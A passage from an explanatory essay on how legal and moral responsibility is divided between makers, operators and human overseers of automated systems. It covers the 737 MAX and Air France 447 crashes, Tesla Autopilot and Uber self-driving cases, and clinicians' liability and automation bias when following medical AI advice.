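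No one has gone to prison for either crash. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to avoid trial on a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot in 2022. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The government settled for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. In the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted liability for compensation, and most families settled. In November 2025, the first jury to reach a verdict awarded one victim's family $28 million. The jury did not have to divide fault between Boeing and the pilots because Boeing had already accepted liability.

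### Could a typical crew have coped?

Two probabilities largely decide what the formal rules would give in these cases. Let $p$ be the chance that a competent crew would have crashed with the same aircraft and training. Let $q$ be the chance that the actual crew would have crashed even with a better design and better training. Counting the crash as 1 unit of harm, and the maker and airline as one party $C$ beside the crew $O$,

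$$v(\{C\}) = p, \quad v(\{O\}) = q, \quad v(\{C,O\}) = 1.$$

The Shapley shares are therefore

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p - q), \qquad \phi_O = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p + q).$$

The but-for test charges the companies $1 - q$ and the crew $1 - p$.

| Assumption | But-for test (companies / crew) | Shapley value (companies / crew) |
|---|---|---|
| A competent crew copes, and better design and training would not have saved this crew | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
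| A competent crew copes, and better design and training would have saved this crew | 100% / 100% | 50% / 50% |
| Two competent crews in three crash, and better design and training would have saved this crew | 100% / 33% | 83% / 17% |
| No crew copes, and better design and training would have saved this crew | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The lawyers for Airbus and Air France in effect argued for the first row, where the companies are null players. The court's phrase "solely and entirely responsible" fits only the last row, where the crew is a null player.

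For flight 447, the thirteen earlier flights suggest that $p$ was low, so the last row is hard to defend. But even if those flights were a random sample, thirteen safe outcomes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in five. The French courts disagreed mainly about $q$, which is harder to estimate because the pilots were reacting to what the cockpit showed them. If a clear message would have stopped the climb, the second row is about right. Counting Airbus and Air France separately would reduce the crew's share to a third, provided all three parties' lapses were necessary for the crash.

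The 737 MAX is closer to the third row. Three crews are known to have faced an MCAS malfunction in flight, and two of them crashed. The sample is tiny, but the surviving crew had an extra pilot, so the risk for a normal crew may have been higher than two in three. Without the malfunction, the two crews that crashed would not have had to struggle to control the aircraft, so $q$ was close to zero.

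On this evidence, the Air France pilots deserve a larger share of the responsibility than the MAX pilots, though criminal courts convicted Airbus and Air France and not Boeing. The outcomes differed because French prosecutors had to show that negligence caused deaths, while American prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving a regulator.

A maker can still be responsible when $p$ is low. A crew has done enough if it performs as well as competent crews usually do. But an airliner makes thousands of flights, so its designers also have to plan for crews that react unusually badly.

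The Lion Air investigation shows that each party's share of responsibility also depends on what one counts. KNKT listed nine contributing factors, and its head said that avoiding any one of them might have prevented the crash, according to ANTARA. If all nine were necessary, each passes the but-for test, and the Shapley value gives each a ninth. Five concerned the aircraft's design, certification or manuals, two the airline's maintenance and record-keeping, one a repair shop's faulty work on the sensor, and one the crew's handling of the emergency. Boeing's share would be five ninths if it answered for all five in the first group. If responsibility were instead divided by party, Boeing, Lion Air, the repair shop and the crew would each get a quarter. The five-ninths figure is also doubtful because two of Boeing's five factors describe much the same decision to rely on one sensor.

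### Investigation without blame

KNKT could publish nine factors without weighing them because nobody's damages depended on its findings. Under an international convention, accident investigators work only to prevent further accidents. The BEA states at the front of its report that its investigations "are not intended to apportion blame or liability". Courts carry out separate inquiries. EU law forbids treating a safety recommendation as a presumption of blame, and American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its factual findings.

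The separation encourages people to talk about their mistakes. It also lets investigators recommend a change that would probably help, whereas the French courts had to be certain of a causal link before they could convict. But a report that assigns no blame can still influence whom readers blame. The BEA summarised the crash as a succession of six events, five of which were things the crew did or failed to do. Training, displays and failures to learn from earlier incidents appeared in a second list of factors that explained those events. A journalist who quoted only the first list would make the crash look like pilot error.

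Investigators also get results faster than courts. Air France had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash, and it replaced all its probes of the type involved within eleven days after it. The airline added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed and high-altitude stalls that summer. European regulators banned that type of probe from the A330 the same year. The BEA later recommended reviewing the stall warning's behaviour at very low measured speeds. The manslaughter conviction came nearly seventeen years after the crash, and analysts did not expect it to change regulators' views, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

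According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess its assumptions about 737 MAX pilots and, where necessary, change the aircraft's design to limit the harm when pilots do not act as expected. The NTSB cannot order such changes because it is not a regulator. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded until late 2020, when Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event and never overpower the pilots. The FAA also required simulator training.

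Flights that end safely are harder to learn from. Before the Air France crash, Airbus, the airline and regulators had shared a lot of information about icing, but the BEA found that they had not noticed crews' repeated failure to use the procedure. They had counted the procedure as a safeguard, and no flight had gone badly enough to make them question it.

Even a fatal crash may not be enough to ground an aircraft with a known flaw. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and Ethiopian 302 crashed three months after the estimate.

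## How has fault been divided in driver-assist crashes?

Boeing relied on professional pilots to correct its software's mistakes. Carmakers rely on anyone with a driving licence.

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it controls both, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person can look away until the car signals them to take over. A Level 4 car does not need a person to take over within its conditions, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere.

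The levels of driving automation describe who has to watch for danger, not how well the car steers. A Level 2 car can stay in its lane for hours and still drive into a hazard that its designers left for the driver to handle. In 2019, for example, Tesla's Autopilot did not stop for stop signs.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury divided the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash for the first time. Before the trial, the judge set out the facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), and both sides accepted most of them.

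On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering, and its cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee sped up to 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, lightly enough that Autopilot kept steering. A dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake, and he got no other alert for more than a minute.

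Then McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the crash. The car went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

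McGee admitted that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at his speed. Both sides agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds, so under the old doctrine of last clear chance, he alone would be at fault.

Tesla had earlier chosen to let drivers turn on Autopilot's steering outside highways and limited-access roads, although its manual said the feature was only for those roads. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had advised Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to detect inattention better. Tesla did not reply. Its records also showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, and that he had often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on. On his last trip, Autopilot had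 already locked him out once, and he was one warning away from a second lockout.

### How 33% became $243 million

The victims' lawyers said the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla's lawyer answered that people drop their phones in any car, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. The victims' own experts had conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it.

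McGee's testimony helped both sides. He knew the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to stay alert. But he had also thought Autopilot "would assist me should I have a failure".

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla owed only its share of the compensation. To punish Tesla, the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Tesla has to pay in full.

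| | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The verdict did not require anyone to pay the other 67% of the compensation, about $86 million, because McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. Without the punitive damages, the victims would have collected a third of their losses from Tesla plus the amount of McGee's settlement.

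The formula from the aviation cases gives a rough idea of what a 33% share implies. An attentive driver would almost certainly have stopped, so $p$, the chance that a competent driver would have crashed in the same car, is close to zero. The maker's Shapley share is then

$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q),$$

where $q$ is the chance that McGee would have crashed even in a better-designed car. A share of 33% corresponds to $q = 0.34$, meaning that a better design would have prevented about two crashes in three like this one. Tesla's defence amounts to saying that $q$ was 1. Even if $q$ was zero, the Shapley value would give Tesla no more than half. The jurors did not calculate anything of the kind, as far as anyone knows, and they may have cared more about Tesla's marketing than about probabilities.

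### The appeal

In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It also objected to the jury hearing about Elon Musk's boasts, other crashes and the company's handling of crash data. The judge denied the request in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

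Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the product was made. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three missing features were not standard in 2019, and that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane could brake needlessly and cause crashes. The point about braking is good. The argument is weaker for the other two features, because General Motors had sold a Cadillac since 2017 with a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's face. Few cars had such a system, but it was clearly possible to build one.

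The business groups also warn that carmakers will drop useful safety features if they have to pay whenever a reckless driver misuses one. But the victims objected to Tesla letting people use Autopilot where it had told them not to in its own manual, rather than to the feature itself.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Florida requires misconduct comparable to manslaughter, and in 2025 a state appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business law group, argues that punitive damages are wrong where the maker met industry standards and took steps to reduce the risk, and where someone else was mainly at fault. Accepting the last reason would count McGee's fault twice, once to cut the compensation by two thirds and again to rule out punishment. A driver's carelessness doesn't make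 a company's conduct less reckless. The first two reasons are stronger because they concern what Tesla did.

Tesla argues that even if punitive damages are allowed, Florida caps them at three times the compensation. Tesla calculates the cap from its own share of the compensation, which gives about $128 million. Using the full $129 million would give $387 million, well above the award. On Tesla's reading, each percentage point of fault shifted from Tesla to the driver overseeing the system cuts the compensation Tesla owes by $1.3 million and the cap by another $3.9 million. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than a 1:1 ratio of punitive damages to compensation here, or about $43 million.

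Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have filed a brief supporting Tesla. It also reports that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, because a researcher had recovered crash data that the company had told the victims did not exist. If nobody had found the data, a rule that gives every party the benefit of missing evidence would have rewarded Tesla.

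### If the driver had been the victim

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the cars' own drivers. Suppose McGee had suffered Angulo's injuries in the same crash, with fault divided the same way. In a state such as California, which reduces a victim's compensation by their share of fault and has no cut-off, he would collect 33% of $70 million, or $23.1 million. In most states he would collect nothing, because his share of the fault is above 50%. Florida adopted that cut-off in 2023, too late to affect the 2019 crash.

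The damages a maker owes for the same flaw can therefore fall from tens of millions of dollars to zero depending on who is hurt. A jury that wants an injured driver to get something has to put at least half the fault on the maker, which is hard to do when the driver was looking at the floor.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The maker was on trial in Benavides, but the overseer was the only person convicted after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car was a Volvo with experimental software meant to eventually drive without human help. Uber had built the software and employed the overseer, safety driver Rafaela Vasquez, so it was both maker and deployer.

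Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and most of that time was used up by a one-second delay that Uber had programmed before hard braking to avoid braking for false alarms.

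Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Managers had video of their drivers but seldom checked it. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

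The distinction between a "probable cause" and a "contributing factor" makes Vasquez's part sound larger than the findings suggest. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking so that it wouldn't interfere with the test software. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with the braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. If an attentive driver would have avoided her too, then $p$ is about 0, $q$ is about 0.15, and the Shapley value assigns 42.5% of the responsibility to Uber and 57.5% to Vasquez. This calculation changes only the braking. If there had also been a second person in the car, $q$ would be lower still and the shares would be closer to equal.

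Criminal law had no way to divide fault like that. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

Vasquez broke a duty that almost anyone could have kept. But Uber had left her to monitor the car alone at night, and it knew far more than she did about how people lose attention in that job.

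### The crash in Katy

A driver can also wrongly blame the machine. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. According to Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (2026), the driver told police he had been using the car's self-driving software. He also said he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

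Data from the car showed something different. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had turned on the software, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and classifies as Level 2. But he had then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph where the limit was 30. Prosecutors had already charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy's *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving*.

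News reports treated this as clearing the software, but the NTSB's report is preliminary and the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. If the driver was unconscious with his foot on the pedal, investigators may ask whether the car could have detected this. If he was awake, it is hard to see what share of the fault Tesla could have, unless one thinks a car should not speed up when its driver presses the accelerator. McGee had also used the accelerator to override his car, but he pressed it less than 20% of the way, and Autopilot kept steering. A driver who floors the pedal has plainly taken over, but one who presses it lightly can easily misjudge whether the car is still driving, because it keeps steering but may not brake.

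Without the data, the case would have depended on whether to believe the driver or Tesla. Tesla took four days to publish its version and the NTSB took less than four weeks to confirm it, whereas the victims in Benavides waited years for the data from their crash.

### Few cases reach a jury

Juries had decided only a handful of these cases by late 2026. Two California juries found for Tesla in 2023, and the company has settled most of the rest. In June 2026 it settled a case in which a car using Full Self-Driving killed a pedestrian, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). In September it settled another case shortly before trial, as Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) also reported. In that case, a Model S on Autopilot going about 70 mph hit a fire engine parked across a California motorway, killing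 the driver and badly injuring his brother.

The settlement terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how the parties valued the driver's fault. A company has most reason to settle the cases it expects to lose, which would make jury verdicts more favourable to makers than the full set of cases warrants. Victims with weak cases also settle or give up, which has the opposite effect. The 33% in Benavides is one jury's view of one unusually well-documented driver, and it would be a mistake to treat it as typical of Level 2 crashes.

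### How much attention can design secure?

The case against makers depends on whether a better design would have kept the driver watching. In 2019, Tesla's cars checked drivers' attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers with a high degree of control over the car, and that its name encouraged people to trust it too much. Tesla recalled the cars in 2023 to strengthen the warnings, but still did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida notes that NHTSA then opened a second investigation after 20 crashes in cars that had received the fix.

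Warnings do change how drivers behave. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, lent a Tesla to 14 people who had never used Autopilot and recorded them for about a month each. They set off 3,858 attention warnings in more than 12,000 miles. They responded to most of them within a few seconds, often by nudging the wheel, and fewer warnings escalated after the first week. The researchers cautioned that drivers who learn to clear a warning have not necessarily learned to watch the road. McGee, with his 23 lockouts, is an extreme example of a driver who had learned how to get Autopilot back.

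Cameras that track the eyes are better at detecting when a driver isn't looking up. They would probably have detected McGee reaching for the floor, though a warning at that moment might have come too late. But a driver can look at the road and still crash. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo reported a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a car that seemed to drive almost perfectly. The researchers told them that the car had limits, and reminded some groups to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. At the end, the car headed for a stationary object, and 21 of the 76 hit it even though they were looking at it. Some said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it.

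That result undermines both the maker's claim that warning drivers is an adequate safeguard and the claim that a camera would have fixed the problem, since more than a quarter of drivers who had been warned and were watching still failed. Preventing people from using the system on roads it can't handle may do more than any amount of monitoring, because drivers would have to intervene less often.

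Carmakers have been slow to use even the measures they already have. In 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 driver-assistance systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

### Makers that accept liability

Some carmakers have offered to pay for crashes that happen while their system is driving. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility if a fault in Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for motorway traffic, caused a crash. In 2025, the Chinese carmaker BYD offered to cover losses from accidents that its automated parking causes in China, so owners would not need to claim on their insurance.

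These promises are narrow. Volvo made its promise years before it had such a car to sell. Drive Pilot worked only on certain roads and at limited speeds, and a driver who ignored its request to take over became responsible again, much as under Britain's planned scheme. Mercedes left it out of its updated S-Class in early 2026, reportedly because of weak demand and high costs. The promise on parking covers accidents that seldom kill anyone. Still, the promises show that a maker can price this risk when it controls where and how the system drives. None of them covers Level 2 driving on the open road, where the maker has much less control and a driver can be blamed.

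## Who answers when a clinician follows or rejects an AI's advice?

A clinician who disagrees with an AI system often can't tell which of them is right until the patient gets better or worse, whereas a driver who takes over from a car can usually see the road. Under malpractice law, the part of tort law that deals with careless treatment, a clinician can be wrong without being liable. The patient must prove that the clinician fell short of what a reasonable clinician would have done in the same circumstances, and that this caused the injury. There are four possible cases.

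| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The patient does well and has no claim | The patient is harmed, and the clinician is liable if a reasonable clinician would have accepted the advice |
| Advice is wrong | The patient is harmed, and the clinician is liable if a reasonable clinician would have noticed the error | The patient does well and has no claim |

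Lawsuits normally arise when a clinician follows wrong advice or rejects correct advice, so courts hardly ever hear about a clinician who caught an AI's mistake. In both kinds of lawsuit, the AI's advice is evidence, much like a colleague's opinion, and following it is not in itself a defence. Kenneth Rashbaum, a malpractice defence lawyer interviewed by The Hospitalist, considers over-reliance on such systems a pressing legal risk.

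In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen considered eight scenarios, which also distinguished advice that matched standard care from advice that didn't. They concluded that doctors risk liability only if they depart from standard care and the patient is injured, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. On this view, a doctor who rejects an unusual dose that would have saved the patient avoids liability, and the legally "safest" use of AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. But using AI only this way can't help patients for whom standard care is wrong.

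### Would jurors blame a doctor for ignoring the AI?

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how jurors might judge doctors who accept or reject an AI system's advice. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor did one or the other and the patient was harmed. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give non-standard care did not, even though the doctor gave standard care in both cases.

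Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American juries choose between experts hired by each side. In the story, chemotherapy harms a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

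| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Among the Americans, following the AI's advice raised the rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.3 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. A doctor who gets unusual advice can get only one of these increases, which explains why accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings. The German doctors gave a colleague who accepted unusual advice as much credit as one who accepted standard advice.

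Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not stop doctors from using AI. That seems right within limits, but every average in the table is above the midpoint of the scale, so we can't tell from these ratings how many doctors would lose in court. The story also concerned a choice of treatment, where reasonable doctors can differ, whereas missing something on a scan is harder to defend.

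In a study published in *NEJM AI*, researchers asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed cases, 56% sided with the patient when no AI was mentioned, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the system had found it.

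Part of this penalty is reasonable. A flag gives the radiologist a reason to look again, and a correct one suggests that the bleed was detectable. But a flag is a weak warning if most flags are false. In the version where both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the system's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people assume AI gets everything right unless they are told about its errors.

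In 2026, some of the same researchers tested whether the order of work affects how people judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. The radiologist either read the scan once, after seeing the flag, or read it first without AI and then again with it. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 people (75%) sided with the patient after a single reading and 74 of 140 (53%) after two.

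The patient's outcome was equally bad in both versions. Jurors may have given credit for the extra effort or for an opinion formed before the machine could influence it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Mock jurors may judge differently from real ones, but their views still matter outside court because most malpractice cases settle, and lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do.

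### How often do clinicians accept wrong advice?

Whether it is fair to blame a clinician for following bad advice depends on how many competent clinicians would have noticed the error. Recent experiments have produced very different estimates of that number.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, based on records from real cases. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and an AI system scored the likelihood of each. When the system was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 50% of the time after seeing its score, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI.

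Half of the participants instead saw a version that hid its wrong scores, along with a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". This recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message were significantly more likely than clinicians without AI to leave a condition untreated when it needed treatment. They may have read a hidden score as a "no", even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that.

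This complicates Qi and colleagues' rule for systems that pass difficult cases to a human. Under that rule, the AI side is responsible for errors the clinician would have avoided alone, which would include errors caused by the message itself. But nobody can observe what the clinician would have decided without the system in any single case.

Training does not fully protect doctors from wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.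 Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 24 percentage points lower. The trial shows that the training wasn't enough to prevent this loss, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course.

A pilot study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), found an even higher rate. Its 68 participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They trusted the wrong recommendations less but often accepted them anyway. After each case they learned whether the AI had been right, and it was wrong more than half the time, so they had good reason to become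 suspicious. The study relied on an online panel and did not verify participants' credentials, so the exact figure is doubtful.

Explanations can help or hurt depending on their form. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each and left GPT-4's natural mistakes in place. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses showed no statistically significant improvement over the group without AI, and when the top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, they adopted it 80% of the time. A ranked list resembles the way doctors normally reason, so a designer could easily have expected it to be safer.

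Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find the model's errors, but their figures give this only limited support. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 31% of the time when the model gave a single answer with little or no explanation. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading doctors to accept correct answers.

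The best result for human oversight comes from a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin as the patient. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) showed 38 doctors safe and dangerous drug doses that supposedly came from an AI system. The doctors stopped 83% of the dangerous doses, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion, and 29% of the safe ones. But the dangerous doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and each had chosen a dose before seeing the AI's.

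Clinicians find subtler errors harder to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced got 20% of the ratings right, down from 80%, and the most experienced got 46%, down from 82%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found a much lower rate of automation bias, about 7%. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

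A court would therefore need to know how competent clinicians respond to the kind of mistake at issue, on a similar screen and with a similar workload, rather than rely on one general rate of human error. Even then, average conduct isn't always reasonable, because a whole profession can be careless. But if most competent clinicians would have accepted the same advice, it is hard to see what the clinician in question should have done differently.

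### Thirty alerts for one patient

Clinicians in these experiments usually had time to look at each recommendation, but in a hospital they may have to decide which ones to look at. Many hospitals, for example, use software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American maker of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

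Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an area under the curve of 0.63, which means that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than one who did not, compared with 50% for random scores. The model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of inpatients but identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, according to MedCity News (2021). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, at the usual threshold, the model caught a third of all sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

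Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and that its analysis wasn't wrong. A hospital that read only Epic's figures could easily have expected too much of the model, and so could its nurses.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found it better than the old version on every measure. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations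 still used the original.

The better model still produces a lot of false alarms. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. If each alert takes ten minutes, that is about 3.5 to 6 hours of work. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the volume but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The right threshold also depends on the hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, whereas Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, its clinicians would have received fewer false alarms but also fewer warnings about patients who needed treatment.

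Only 3% to 5% of alerts are followed by sepsis within 12 hours, or one case for every 21 to 35 alerts. Sepsis can kill, so staff should probably answer the alerts even so. But a nurse who has two hours to answer alerts that would take six must ignore most of them. The maker determined how well the score separates sick patients from others, and the hospital chose the threshold and the staffing. A malpractice claim over the ignored alert alone does not address what the maker and the hospital did.

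### Few court cases, and contracts that settle the bill

Courts have given little guidance on any of this. Tacconelli and colleagues used a made-up case partly because there were still too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. The closest precedents involve ordinary software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a doctor meant to order continuous monitoring of a patient's oxygen level after surgery, but the order she entered in the software did not produce it, and the patient suffered brain damage. A federal appeals court revived a claim that the software's design was at fault.

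A newer lawsuit, *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in July 2026, involves no clinician. A Florida pastor alleges that he relied on ChatGPT's medical guidance and nearly died. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes the case as a first test of whether product liability, combined with newer state laws on licensing and AI disclosure, can apply to a chatbot's design. OpenAI's spokesman replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should not replace medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026). OpenAI can't argue that a doctor should have caught the error, as it might under the learned intermediary rule, so it has to point to its own warnings and the patient's conduct.

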